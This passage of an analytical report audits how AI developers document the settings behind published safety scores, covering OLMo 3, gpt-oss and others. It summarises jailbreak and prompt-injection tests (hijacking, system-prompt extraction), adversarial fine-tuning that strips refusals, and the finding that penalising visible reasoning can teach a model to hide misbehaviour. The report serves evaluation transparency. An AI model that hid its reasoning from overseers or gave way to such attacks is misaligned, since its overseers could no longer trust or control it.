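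AI2's safety tables leave out RL-Zero, a set of research models that AI2 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Latif and colleagues found that these models' unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%, depending on the training task.

### Tests that AI2 did not use during training

AI2 checked its models against the original six tests during development, which makes it easier to overfit to those tests. There is also overlap in the data, since OLMo 3's training data includes about 38,000 examples from WildGuard's dataset and 41,000 from WildJailbreak's. Readers can find this out only because AI2 documents its training data.

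The four new tests are a partial safeguard because AI2 did not use them during development. The most useful is StrongReject, a set of jailbreaks with a grader based on Google's Gemma 2B. OLMo 3 7B scored 79.0 in its Think version and 88.1 in its Instruct version, so Think still trails, but by 9 points compared with 52 on DAN. BBQ measures social bias. Toxigen prompts models to write toxic sentences about demographic groups, and all nine models in the 7B Instruct comparison scored 100, so the test can't distinguish between them.

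WMDP scores need the most careful interpretation because a model will look safer if it knows less or follows instructions poorly. The benchmark consists of 734 multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and AI2 reports the share a model gets wrong as its safety score. Answers that aren't in the expected format also count as wrong.

AI2 also ran the full suite on other developers' models, which fills some of the gaps that DeepSeek and Google left. DeepSeek's 7B distilled model refused 4.5% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and scored 50.7 on HarmBench. Between Google's Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B, the HarmBench score fell from 90.8 to 71.4, and refusals of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts fell from 40% to 17%. These results support the outside finding that Gemma 3 was easier to jailbreak than Gemma 2.

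### From a score to a command

For OLMo 3 7B Think's DAN score of 23.4, the paper gives the number of prompts, temperature, top-p, number of runs, grader and label. AI2's descriptions of its general settings and safety scoring don't include a chat template, system prompt or maximum answer length, and they don't identify which 300 prompts AI2 sampled from a larger set. With only 300 prompts, the score has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, however many times AI2 repeats the test.

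AI2's published instructions for using its own computing cluster include a command that runs `run_all_generation_benchmarks.py`, a script from its Safety-Eval repository. The command specifies a model, a chat template and two files for saving results. It doesn't set a temperature, top-p or answer length, so the script must get these from defaults elsewhere in the code.

The example also uses an older model, Tülu 2 7B, with a template called "tulu2". Someone who changed only the model name to test OLMo 3 would send it prompts in the wrong format. The same kind of mistake made Mistral 7B look safer.

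AI2's commands for general benchmarks, on the same page, instead include an option to use the template in the model's own files, which is the most likely choice for OLMo 3. One of these commands also caps answers at 8,096 tokens, but it is for maths problems.

For this score, the paper gives the sampling values, and the code is the best evidence for the template. Neither the paper's description of the settings nor the command includes a system prompt. AI2's sample code for Tülu 3 does include one, which tells the model to talk like a pirate, but it only demonstrates the format and could be mistaken for a test setting.

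It is also unclear which repository produced the score. The OLMo 3 paper lists OLMES as AI2's evaluation code, but the published safety command uses Safety-Eval. Neither the paper's list nor the command specifies a version of the code. AI2 probably knows the version, because its job-submission program copies the code at a specific commit, a saved version with its own identifier. Printing that identifier beside each score would be enough to identify the code.

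### Why open code doesn't settle the matter

Evaluation code can change after a developer publishes a score. AI2's *open instruct* (2023), an early guide to its training code, lists built-in scripts for XSTest and Toxigen. The current version, *Welcome to Open Instruct*, describes the built-in evaluations as "now unmaintained" and recommends OLMES, which AI2 used for Tülu 3. AI2 also records that in September 2023 it switched to a different library for a helpfulness test and that the switch would change numbers in its paper. Anyone who used the updated code to check the original paper would have gotten different results for the same model.

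AI2's safety command also loads a prebuilt software environment from Beaker, the system that runs jobs on its cluster. An outsider without access to that environment would have to guess the library versions, and a different version could change a template or a default.

The grader, WildGuard, is less of a concern because anyone with a copy could continue to use it if AI2 withdrew the download, although new testers would lose access. NVIDIA's *Safety Harness Evaluations* explains that testers have to run WildGuard themselves, with an access token from Hugging Face. A hosted grader becomes unavailable to everyone if its provider retires it. AI2's safety command passes along an OpenAI key, so some tests in that repository may rely on a hosted OpenAI model. AI2 changed the judge for AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1, partly because the new judge cost about 90% less.

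Other organisations document some of these details better. NVIDIA's *safety_eval* gives a version number for its test software (26.03). For one test, NVIDIA also lists the default temperature (0.6), top-p (0.95) and answer length (6,144 tokens), and states that the grader receives the model's reasoning. A developer could still override these defaults without telling anyone.

Publishing the records of each run avoids that problem. Like AI2's suite, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) includes HarmBench and XSTest. As with R1, Stanford publishes the files from its runs. Stanford NLP (2024) provides the requests and the model's answers for one run of an OpenAI model, so readers can check what the model received even if the code has since changed. AI2's command already saves individual results, so AI2 could probably publish them with little extra work.

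### Disclosure grades for AI2

"Open" again means that a reader still has to check the documents or files.

| Release | Published safety results | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 2024 | Open | Its technical report |
| Tülu 3 | Six-test suite | Its own report, for the temperature and WildGuard labels |
| OLMo 2 | Six-test suite; later results in the OLMo 3 paper | Its own report, for the original temperature |
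| OLMo 3 and 3.1, Think and Instruct | Ten tests | Settings, graded below |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero | None in the safety tables | The model cards |

The grades below are for OLMo 3 7B Think's DAN score.

| Setting | What a reader finds | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p | 0.7 and 0.95 | Stated for the test |
| Number of runs | Three, averaged | Stated for the test |
| Grader | WildGuard's refusal label | Stated for the test |
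| Text shown to the grader | The answer without its reasoning | Stated for the document in general |
| Harness | OLMES, with no version | Stated for the document in general |
| Chat template | Included with the model, but not tied to this test | Recoverable from released files |
| System prompt | Nothing | Open |
| Cap on answer length | A maximum, with no value | Open |
| Numerical precision | Nothing | Open |

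The unreported cap on answer length could particularly affect Think models, which may run out of tokens before they answer. WildGuard would probably not label an empty answer a refusal, so the model would fail a DAN prompt without writing anything harmful. The same empty answer could pass WildGuardTest, which checks for harm instead of refusal.

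## OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI describes the settings it used to test gpt-oss on maths and coding more clearly than the settings for most of its safety tests. The August 2025 model card covers two text-only reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

OpenAI reports capability results at high reasoning with the model's default system prompt. The metric is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. A table also gives results at all three reasoning levels. On AIME 2025, a maths competition, the larger model without tools scored 50.4% at low, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high.

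The gpt-oss model card has five tables on disallowed content, jailbreaks and conflicting instructions, with a single score per model for each test. OpenAI doesn't state the reasoning level, temperature, top-p or system prompt for any of them. Shortly before the tables, it says only that the card's results describe "default performance" unless otherwise noted.

### What "default" could mean

OpenAI's documents support at least three meanings:

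- **Medium reasoning.** OpenAI's guide to harmony, the gpt-oss prompt format, gives medium as the level the model uses by default. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the same default for a related pair of models.
- **High reasoning.** OpenAI ran the capability tests at high with what it calls the default system prompt. The harmony guide's "most basic system message" also sets reasoning to high.
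- **The model as released, at any reasoning level.** In the card's introduction, OpenAI compares the "default performance" of other open models with the "adversarially fine-tuned performance" of gpt-oss-120b. There, "default" means that nobody has retrained the model.

The last meaning fits best, because OpenAI discusses fine-tuned versions next. If this reading is right, OpenAI never specified a reasoning level for these safety tests. A tester who left the level out would get medium, while one who copied the guide's basic system message would get high. Both could fairly claim to have used the default.

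In one outside test, changing the reasoning level from medium to high raised the larger model's safety score by about 16 points. The choice of level could therefore affect OpenAI's safety results and their comparison with o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI hosts. OpenAI labels o4-mini's scores "high" in its table of language results but gives no level for it in the safety tables.

OpenAI did vary the reasoning level for HealthBench, which it uses to measure "performance and safety" in conversations about health. The larger model's score rose from 53.0% at low to 57.6% at high. On a subset that several doctors had checked, the score stayed at about 90% at every level. These results don't show how reasoning affects refusals, but OpenAI could presumably have run the refusal tests at all three levels too.

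### Refusals and jailbreaks

OpenAI tested with two sets of requests for disallowed content. It calls the older set "standard" and says recent models do too well on it for the results to be informative. The newer set, Production Benchmarks, has longer conversations that are closer to real use. The scores below are the share of answers that the graders did not judge unsafe, and the last row is a simple average across categories.

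| Category | 120b, standard | 120b, production | 20b, production | o4-mini, production | GPT-4o, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, non-violent | 1.000 | 0.692 | 0.656 | 0.658 | 0.573 |
| Illicit, violent | 1.000 | 0.817 | 0.744 | 0.845 | 0.633 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.866 | 0.862 | 0.939 |
| Average of all categories | 0.994 | 0.882 | 0.848 | 0.826 | 0.812 |

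The larger model's violation rate for non-violent illicit requests is zero on one test set and about 31% on the other. OpenAI deliberately made the second set harder, so the gap doesn't mean the model became less safe. But deployers whose users have long conversations should expect a rate closer to 31%.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in either set. Some scores in the standard test's sexual-content categories are 1.000, 0.990 and 0.980, which would fit about 100 prompts per category. If so, a category with a perfect score could still have a true violation rate of up to about 3%.

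OpenAI says both gpt-oss models tend to "significantly outperform" o4-mini on the production set. The larger model scores higher in nine of the 11 categories, and its average lead across all 11 is about 6 points. A difference in reasoning level could produce a gap of that size. OpenAI also notes that the smaller model trails o4-mini on violent illicit requests, but doesn't mention that the larger one does too.

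OpenAI doesn't name the language models that graded the answers, or say whether those models saw the reasoning as well as the final answers. As with R1, showing them the reasoning could lower the score. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss's reasoning to look safe, because its earlier research had found that penalising "bad thoughts" can teach a model to hide them while still misbehaving.

For the jailbreak test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks from StrongReject into prompts from its own refusal tests. The larger model scored between 0.979 and 0.993 in the four categories, and the smaller one between 0.960 and 0.982. The larger model scored 0.979 on jailbreaks about non-violent crime but only 0.692 on non-violent illicit requests in the production set, where prompts don't necessarily contain a jailbreak.

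The most likely explanation is that the underlying prompts were easier, especially if they came from the standard set. OpenAI may also have trained the model against similar jailbreaks, since the ones it tested were already known. Either way, the jailbreak scores are a poor guide to how the model handles long conversations. They also can't be compared with AI2's StrongReject scores for OLMo 3, because OpenAI used its own prompts and graders.

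None of the five tables measures false refusals.

### Rules in the system prompt

Harmony ranks messages by who wrote them, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. A company that hosts the model can put its rules in the system message, and its customers can put theirs in the developer message.

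OpenAI tested whether a user could override rules at either level. In its "prompt injection hijacking" test, a system message tells the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and the user tries to make it say the phrase anyway. Other tests check whether a user can extract the system prompt, a forbidden phrase or a password. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Where the rule is | 120b | 20b | o4-mini |
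|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection hijacking | System message | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 |
| System prompt extraction | System message | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Phrase protection | System message | 0.912 | 0.793 | 0.937 |
| Phrase protection | Developer message | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.912 |
| Password protection | System message | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.982 |
| Password protection | Developer message | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.947 |

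In the hijacking test, the larger gpt-oss model failed 22% of the time and the smaller one 36%, compared with 8% for o4-mini. These were deliberate attacks, so the models would fail less often with ordinary users. But an attacker can make repeated attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who made five would succeed at least once 71% of the time against the larger model, 89% against the smaller one and 35% against o4-mini.

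A deployer therefore shouldn't rely on the system prompt alone to enforce a rule. OpenAI warns that system messages may be less effective at preventing jailbreaks in gpt-oss than in o4-mini, and notes that developers can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. A check outside the model, such as software that blocks a discount code from appearing in any answer, would work even if the model disobeyed its instructions. It would also be sensible to keep secrets out of the prompt.

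Saying "access granted" is harmless in itself, so a failure doesn't mean the model gave dangerous help. The high jailbreak scores suggest that refusals trained into the weights are harder to bypass than rules written in a prompt. The risk is greatest for rules that exist only in the prompt, such as an instruction to discuss only the company's own products.

The developer-message results are the most relevant to most deployers, because that is where their own system prompt goes. Phrase protection was about the same in the system and developer messages for the larger model, but 13 points worse in the developer message for the smaller one. The hijacking and extraction tests cover only the system message.

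"Default" is especially unclear for these tests because each one needs a custom instruction. When the rule is in the system message, OpenAI must have changed or replaced the default system prompt, but the card doesn't include the new text. The harmony guide recommends keeping the system message close to a fixed format and putting custom instructions in the developer message.

OpenAI also reports no results for developer messages that contradict the system message, although it raises the concern that developers could use their messages to get around the model's guardrails. It reports none for instructions hidden in tool output, such as a web page that the model reads. Meta tested Muse Glimmer against hidden instructions of this kind. Both companies use the term prompt injection, but their scores measure different things.

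### Retraining the model to test severe risks

OpenAI discloses much more about its tests for severe harm, which follow its Preparedness Framework. This policy sets a "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI also tested unreleased versions of gpt-oss-120b that it had retrained to be as dangerous as possible.

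This method, called adversarial fine-tuning, accounts for the determined attackers whom refusal tests miss. OpenAI's companion paper to the card, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), models an attacker who has expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

The retraining had two parts:

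1. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero.
2. OpenAI trained it on relevant tasks. The biology version practised with a web browser and expert data, and the cybersecurity version practised on hacking challenges.

OpenAI ran these models at the highest reasoning level in both training and testing, so here the level is clear.

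The released gpt-oss scored zero on a test of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After retraining, the model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Readers need to know about the refusals to avoid mistaking the zero for a lack of knowledge. OpenAI also says it graded the test with an o1-preview model without safety training and compared the grader's decisions with a biosecurity expert's.

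For hacking challenges, OpenAI ran each exercise 16 times and reported pass@12, an estimate of the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. By the usual formula, if c of the 16 runs succeed, the result for that exercise is:

pass@12 = 1 − C(16 − c, 12) / C(16, 12)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. One success in 16 runs gives a pass@1 of about 6% but a pass@12 of 75%, and two successes give a pass@12 of 95%. Pass@12 suits a test of what a persistent attacker could achieve, because an attacker may need only one success. Comparing it with the pass@1 results elsewhere in the card would be misleading.

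On professional-level challenges, the retrained cybersecurity model scored only 3 points below o3, a stronger OpenAI model that is below the High threshold. But Wallace and colleagues found that retraining had hardly helped. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference, and the retrained model didn't try to use its browser in 74% of cases.

OpenAI also tested the models in five simulated networks, called cyber ranges. It describes three conditions:

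- The model gets only the goal and a login key.
- It also gets hints in the form of a rough plan.
- It also gets part of the code needed for the attack.

OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation and reports pass@12 without hints and pass@1 with hints. According to the card, no model solved any scenario in either condition.

The card and the paper differ on two results. Wallace and colleagues write that every model scored 0% on the cyber ranges "unless they were given hints", which implies some successes with hints. In a test of practical laboratory knowledge, they found that the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, while o3 ranks first in the card. Both differences may arise because they tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card's numbers come from the released version. They warn that the two sets of numbers aren't exactly comparable.

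The virology test also differs between the card and the paper. The card's main text describes 350 questions and its appendix describes a final set of 322, while the paper uses 101 questions that don't require images. The average human score is 40% in the card and 22% in the paper, so a model's score from one document isn't comparable with the human baseline from the other.

### How OpenAI tested the rival models

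OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make dangerous biological knowledge more available than it already was. It compared the model with three other open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2.

In the long-form biology test, OpenAI's models could browse the web, but the three rival models could not. OpenAI also did not retrain the rivals. The web version of the model card discloses that OpenAI used jailbreak prompts on all three to get past their refusals, but the PDF omits this. Wallace and colleagues also mention rejection sampling, which generally means generating several answers and discarding unsuitable ones, such as refusals.

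These differences mostly favour gpt-oss, which makes OpenAI's conclusion more credible. The company argued that gpt-oss adds little to what is already available, and higher scores for rival models would have strengthened that argument. But the results don't show that the rivals are less dangerous, because Wallace and colleagues say they underestimated what those models could do in the worst case.

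OpenAI also made a fairer comparison, using the released gpt-oss without browsing. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model scored at or near its level. The clearest exception was a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which both the original and the retrained gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models. In tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the retrained gpt-oss still scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1 when R1 could browse too.

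### Outside reviewers

Before the release, OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to review its method for adversarial fine-tuning. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as high urgency. For example, it reported refusals separately from other failures and added a biology test whose questions weren't available online.

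OpenAI explains why it rejected the other three high-urgency recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted OpenAI to let the model generate several candidate answers and keep the best one in all the tests. OpenAI had tried this in some of them and expected little further gain.
- They wanted it to stop using one biology test in its risk thresholds. OpenAI said dropping the test would leave a major gap.
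- They wanted it to estimate how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI said closed models rarely refused its test questions anyway.

The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and test software, so they knew more about the configuration than the public does. They were asked to review only the fine-tuning work. Nobody in this process seems to have been responsible for checking the settings behind the refusal, jailbreak and system-prompt scores, which may partly explain why OpenAI says so little about those settings.

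### The gpt-oss-safeguard models

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to label content according to a policy that the user writes. OpenAI doesn't recommend using them as chatbots, but it tested them as chatbots because anyone who downloads the weights can use them that way. The results are in its *Technical Report* (2025).

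| Test | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production set: illicit, non-violent | 0.692 | 0.674 | 0.656 | 0.585 |
| Production set: self-harm intent | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.893 | 0.835 |
| Prompt injection hijacking | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Phrase protection, developer message | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |

OpenAI describes "minor degradations in certain categories" of the production set, but each safeguard model did worse than the gpt-oss model it was based on in nine of the 11 categories. When the developer message forbade a phrase, the 20b safeguard model withheld it less than half the time. OpenAI's table of phrase and password results labels two columns as the 120b safeguard model, but the last column must be for the 20b model.

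The report doesn't make clear what "default" meant in August. OpenAI gives language results at all three reasoning levels but doesn't state which level it used for the safety tests. The original models' scores match those in the August card exactly, so OpenAI probably copied them instead of rerunning the tests. If it tested the safeguard models at a different level, part of the difference between their scores and the original models' scores would come from the configuration.

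OpenAI ran no new severe-risk tests. It reasoned that the worst-case results from August still applied because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. This reasoning is sound for capability, since the August tests already assumed an attacker who could retrain the model. It doesn't apply to refusals, so the chat tests were still worth running.

The safeguard models have separate scores for their intended use, which is classifying content. When given several policies at once, the larger safeguard model labelled 46.3% of items correctly under all of them, compared with 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b. The scores for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard also measure classification.

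### Disclosure grades for gpt-oss

The table gives a separate grade for each part of the card. "Stated" means that a value is given for the test itself, and "user default" means that OpenAI's guides give users a value without tying it to the test. "Open" again means that a reader still has to check the code and released files.

| Part of the card | Reasoning level | System prompt | Attempts | Grader |
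|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, coding and knowledge | Stated: all three | Stated: the default | Stated: pass@1 | Varies by test |
| Disallowed content | User default: medium | User default | Open | Stated: language models, unnamed |
| Jailbreaks | User default: medium | User default | Open | Stated: the same graders |
| Conflicting instructions | User default: medium | Open: custom text | Open | Open |
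| Biology, retrained model | Stated: highest | Open | Open | Stated for the long-form questions |
| Hacking challenges, retrained model | Stated: highest | Open | Stated: 16 runs, pass@12 | Not needed: the model must find a hidden string |

Temperature and top-p are open in every row, including the severe-risk tests.

Numerical precision is clearer for gpt-oss than for most releases. OpenAI stores most of the weights at about 4 bits each and did the later stages of training in that format, so people who download the model get the compressed version OpenAI designed. The rating for precision is therefore "stated for the document in general".

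The most important settings to establish for the score of 0.692 are probably the reasoning level and the text shown to the graders. OpenAI could state both in one sentence above the table.

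## Which settings are omitted, and what changed between 2023 and 2026

OpenAI didn't state the reasoning level for gpt-oss's refusal tests in August 2025, while Meta stated it for Muse Glimmer's prompt-injection test a year later. This one comparison can't show whether developers in general have become more open. The table below lists the grades for ten releases in the order their developers published the safety results.

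"Test" means the developer stated the setting for the safety test, and "General" means it stated the setting for a wider group of tests. "Files" means released files or user guides contain a value, but there is no evidence that the safety test used it. "Open" means the main documents give no value and a reader still has to check the card, code or files. A dash marks a model without an adjustable reasoning level.

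| Release | Chat template | System prompt | Sampling | Answers per prompt | Reasoning level | Harness | Grader | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Jul 2023 | Files | General | Files | Absent | – | Absent | Test | Open |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Oct 2023 | Open | Test | Open | Open | – | Open | Open | Open |
| Gemma 1, Feb 2024 | Files | Open | Open | Open | – | Open | Test | Open |
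| Qwen2 72B, Jul 2024 | Open | Open | Open | Open | – | Open | Open | Open |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Jul 2024 | Files | Open | Open | Open | – | Open | Open | Test |
| gpt-oss-120b, Aug 2025 | Files | Files | Open | Open | Files | Open | Test | Open |
| DeepSeek R1, Sep 2025 | Open | Open | Open | Open | – | Open | Test | Test |
| OLMo 3 7B Think, Nov 2025 | Files | Open | Test | Test | – | General | Test | Open |
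| Gemma 4, Jul 2026 | Files | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | General | Test |
| Muse Glimmer, Aug 2026 | Files | Open | Files | Test | Test | Open | Open | Open |

The rows cover more than one kind of test. Gemma 4 has no published score, so its grades describe the settings behind Google's claim of few violations. Muse Glimmer's grades are for prompt injection, since Meta published no refusal rate for it. Llama 2 is the only model for which the search has been thorough enough to mark any setting absent. Some of the "Open" marks will turn out to be "Files", almost certainly including the three in the template column, because the template normally comes with the weights.

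The table omits Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek's V4, for which no safety score has turned up so far. It also omits Mistral Large 4, whose settings can't be graded without checking its card.

### The most and least reported settings

Developers report the grader more often than any other setting. Five of the ten specify a grader for the safety test, and Google gives a general description for Gemma 4. The amount of detail varies. Meta provides its full rating scale for Llama 2, while OpenAI does not name the language models it used as graders.

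Only AI2 names an evaluation harness that seems to cover its safety scores, and it doesn't give the version. No developer states which chat template it used in safety testing, but a reader can find a likely one for seven of the ten releases.

The system prompt is the most serious omission, because in the Qwen 2.5 experiment a four-sentence prompt changed the violation rate about ninefold. Only Mistral printed a prompt and clearly tied it to a safety score. The Llama 2 paper is ambiguous about whether Meta's prompt was used in the safety tests. Sampling settings are missing almost as often, and only AI2 gives a temperature for its safety tests, but this matters less because temperature has little effect on an average violation rate.

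Of the 73 cells that apply to a release, 16 (22%) contain "Test" or "General". Four of those 16 belong to AI2.

In six of the ten releases, the developer published at least one setting for a capability test that it left out for the safety result. Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI all say how many answers they sampled for some capability test. DeepSeek also gives its sampling values for capability tests, and OpenAI gives the system prompt and the reasoning level. Google says when Gemma 4's thinking mode was on for capability tests, and Meta names a harness for academic or agentic benchmarks in both the Llama 2 and the Muse Glimmer reports. Poor record-keeping is therefore unlikely to explain most of the omissions.

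A wider audit found a similar imbalance in which results companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twelve companies published capability results, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Two released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests.

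IBM's Granite 3.3 has open weights, so releasing weights doesn't prevent this kind of disclosure. But Meta and DeepSeek each scored only 20% on the Index's five risk indicators, and Alibaba scored zero, all for open-weight models. The scores for Google, OpenAI and Mistral are for closed models and can't be applied to Gemma, gpt-oss or Mistral 7B. The Index covers only companies, so it doesn't include AI2.

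### Changes over time

The five releases from 2023 and 2024 have four "Test" grades in total, and the five from 2025 and 2026 have nine. Without AI2, the later total is six across four releases, which is still a small improvement, but the number of releases is very small.

The improvement also comes partly from which releases are in the table, because a developer that stops publishing safety scores drops out and no longer lowers the average. The clearest change between 2023 and 2026 is that Google and Meta stopped publishing these scores. Google published tables of safety results for Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 but none for Gemma 3 or Gemma 4. Meta published violation rates for Llama 2 and Llama 3 but none for Muse Glimmer. DeepSeek started publishing safety results with R1, but its April 2026 card for V4 has none.

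Disclosure of system prompts also declined, though two early releases are weak evidence of a trend. Both 2023 releases include the text of a safety prompt, and no later developer in the table links a prompt to its safety results. A speculative explanation is that Mistral and Meta printed their prompts because they were offering them to users as a safety feature, while developers who train refusals into the weights have less reason to mention a prompt, even if they used one.

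The Transparency Index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points in the last year and Mistral lost 37. The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the test in between. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, several became stricter, and the list of companies changed. Some of the decline is real, since companies withheld facts they had disclosed a year earlier, but how much can't be determined from the averages.

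### Settings in released files

The table gives little evidence that developers moved the settings out of their papers and into the files that come with the weights. Llama 2's code already contained a template and sampling defaults in 2023, and Muse Glimmer's files contain both in 2026. If the missing templates for Mistral 7B, Qwen2 and R1 also turn up in the files, the template column will look the same in every year.

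The files now include more defaults, such as the reasoning level for gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer. These defaults help people run the model, but they don't show which settings the developer used in its tests. No developer in the table has moved a setting it once printed beside a safety score into a file. AI2 comes closest to disclosing test settings through files because it releases its evaluation code, but it is uncertain which version of the code produced a given score.

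### Severe-risk tests and refusal tests

Documentation also seems to have improved for tests of severe risks, such as help with weapons or hacking, but not for refusal tests. In the gpt-oss model card, for example, OpenAI gives the reasoning level, the number of runs and the exact metric for its hacking tests, but does not clearly state any of the three for its refusal tests.

The gain in detail about severe-risk tests comes only from OpenAI. Meta described its weapons study in detail in 2024, but the Muse Glimmer card refers to a report on a different model for the method. Google published scores for hacking and self-replication with Gemma 2, but none for any severe risk with Gemma 3. On refusal tests, DeepSeek's and AI2's 2025 reports give more detail than Meta's and Alibaba's did in 2024.

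Outside evidence on severe-risk tests comes mainly from closed models. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed a 28-item checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed of spring 2025.

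| Report | Most items met, at least in part, for any one test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

A company's reporting could also vary from test to test. For o3, OpenAI's reporting met 11 of 20 items for a test about laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for one with long-form questions about biological threats. The totals differ because some items don't apply to every test.

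None of the three reports fully described how testers prompted and ran the model, even though they cover the part of safety testing that developers write the most about. Reed and colleagues helped write the checklist they applied, and they acknowledge that others might grade some items differently. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time, but three reports from a single season can't confirm this.

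One of their examples shows why a report should state even small settings. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which each question had one correct choice, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to pick every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the newer model's progress. Because OpenAI had stated the format, outsiders could work out why the two results differed.

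### Reasoning levels

The third possibility is that developers added new settings faster than they started reporting them. Three releases in the table have an adjustable reasoning level, but only the documents for Meta's Muse Glimmer state the level used in a safety test. OpenAI gave a default that could mean several things, and Google stated the mode only for its capability tests. The evidence for this explanation comes from just two developers, and Meta, which published most recently of the three, is an exception.

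Developers seem to leave out most settings of a safety test, whether old or new, so a new setting adds another gap. Temperature was already adjustable when Meta released Llama 2, but only one developer in the table has stated it for a safety test in the three years since. By comparison, one in three is a fairly good record for the reasoning level, a newer setting.

Adjustable reasoning does make the gap more costly, because it can move an average score much further than temperature can.

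### What outside audits ask about

Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields for about three-quarters of the 500 popular models they surveyed. They measured what the cards covered by searching the text for keywords based on a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, so the figure provides little information about test settings.

Some of the keywords are very general. The category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which 256 models matched, includes any word that begins with "capabilit", so "This model has strong coding capabilities" counts as a match. The information security category, with 288 matches, includes "availability" and "integrity". None of the keywords refers to a temperature, a template or a system prompt, so a card could state every setting behind its safety score without matching any of them. A card could also score highly by including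 many warnings, even if it reported no tests.

The study therefore can't be used to grade configurations, but it did find that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts. Demand from users doesn't seem to produce better documentation. Cards from the same developer tended to resemble each other, so it makes sense to compare developers instead of individual models.

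Model cards had gaps in how they described testing before the 2026 releases. According to Chae and colleagues, a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards by Liang and colleagues found notable deficiencies in how the cards described limitations and evaluation procedures.

Chae and colleagues also propose a safety card for open-weight models. It covers how the model responds to direct requests, role play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks, as well as the size of the test set, the type of grader, the name of any judge model and the date. The table compares the card with the Transparency Index and STREAM on the eight settings graded above.

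| Setting | Chae and colleagues' safety card | Transparency Index, 2025 | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | No field | Only through released code and prompts | No separate item |
| System prompt | No field | Only through released code and prompts | How testers prompted the model, with examples if possible |
| Sampling | No field | Only through released code | Strategy; temperature for full credit |
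| Answers per prompt | No field | Only through released code | Number of runs, for full credit |
| Reasoning level | No field | Only through released code | No separate item; limits on time or tokens for full credit |
| Harness | Whether code is available | Released code | Tools and scaffolding |
| Grader | Human, model or both, and which model | Only through released code | Model, instructions and any check against humans |
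| Filters | Whether the model has any, but not whether they were on | Only through released code | Safeguards active in the test |

Meta could have filled in almost all of the safety card's evaluation lines for Llama 2, listing 1,974 prompts and human graders, without saying whether the model had a system prompt, which is the main uncertainty about that score. The card makes numerical results optional because its designers care more about which other models and data shaped a model. That priority is reasonable for tracing where a model's behaviour comes from, but it lets developers choose which test conditions to report.

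One Transparency Index indicator requires code and prompts, and most companies fail it. The indicator gives no partial credit for stating a temperature in prose, so a developer that discloses five settings this way scores the same as one that discloses none. The index has separate indicators for the default system prompt and for quantization, but both concern the model that customers use. A company can earn both points and still publish a safety score without disclosing the system prompt or quantization used in the test.

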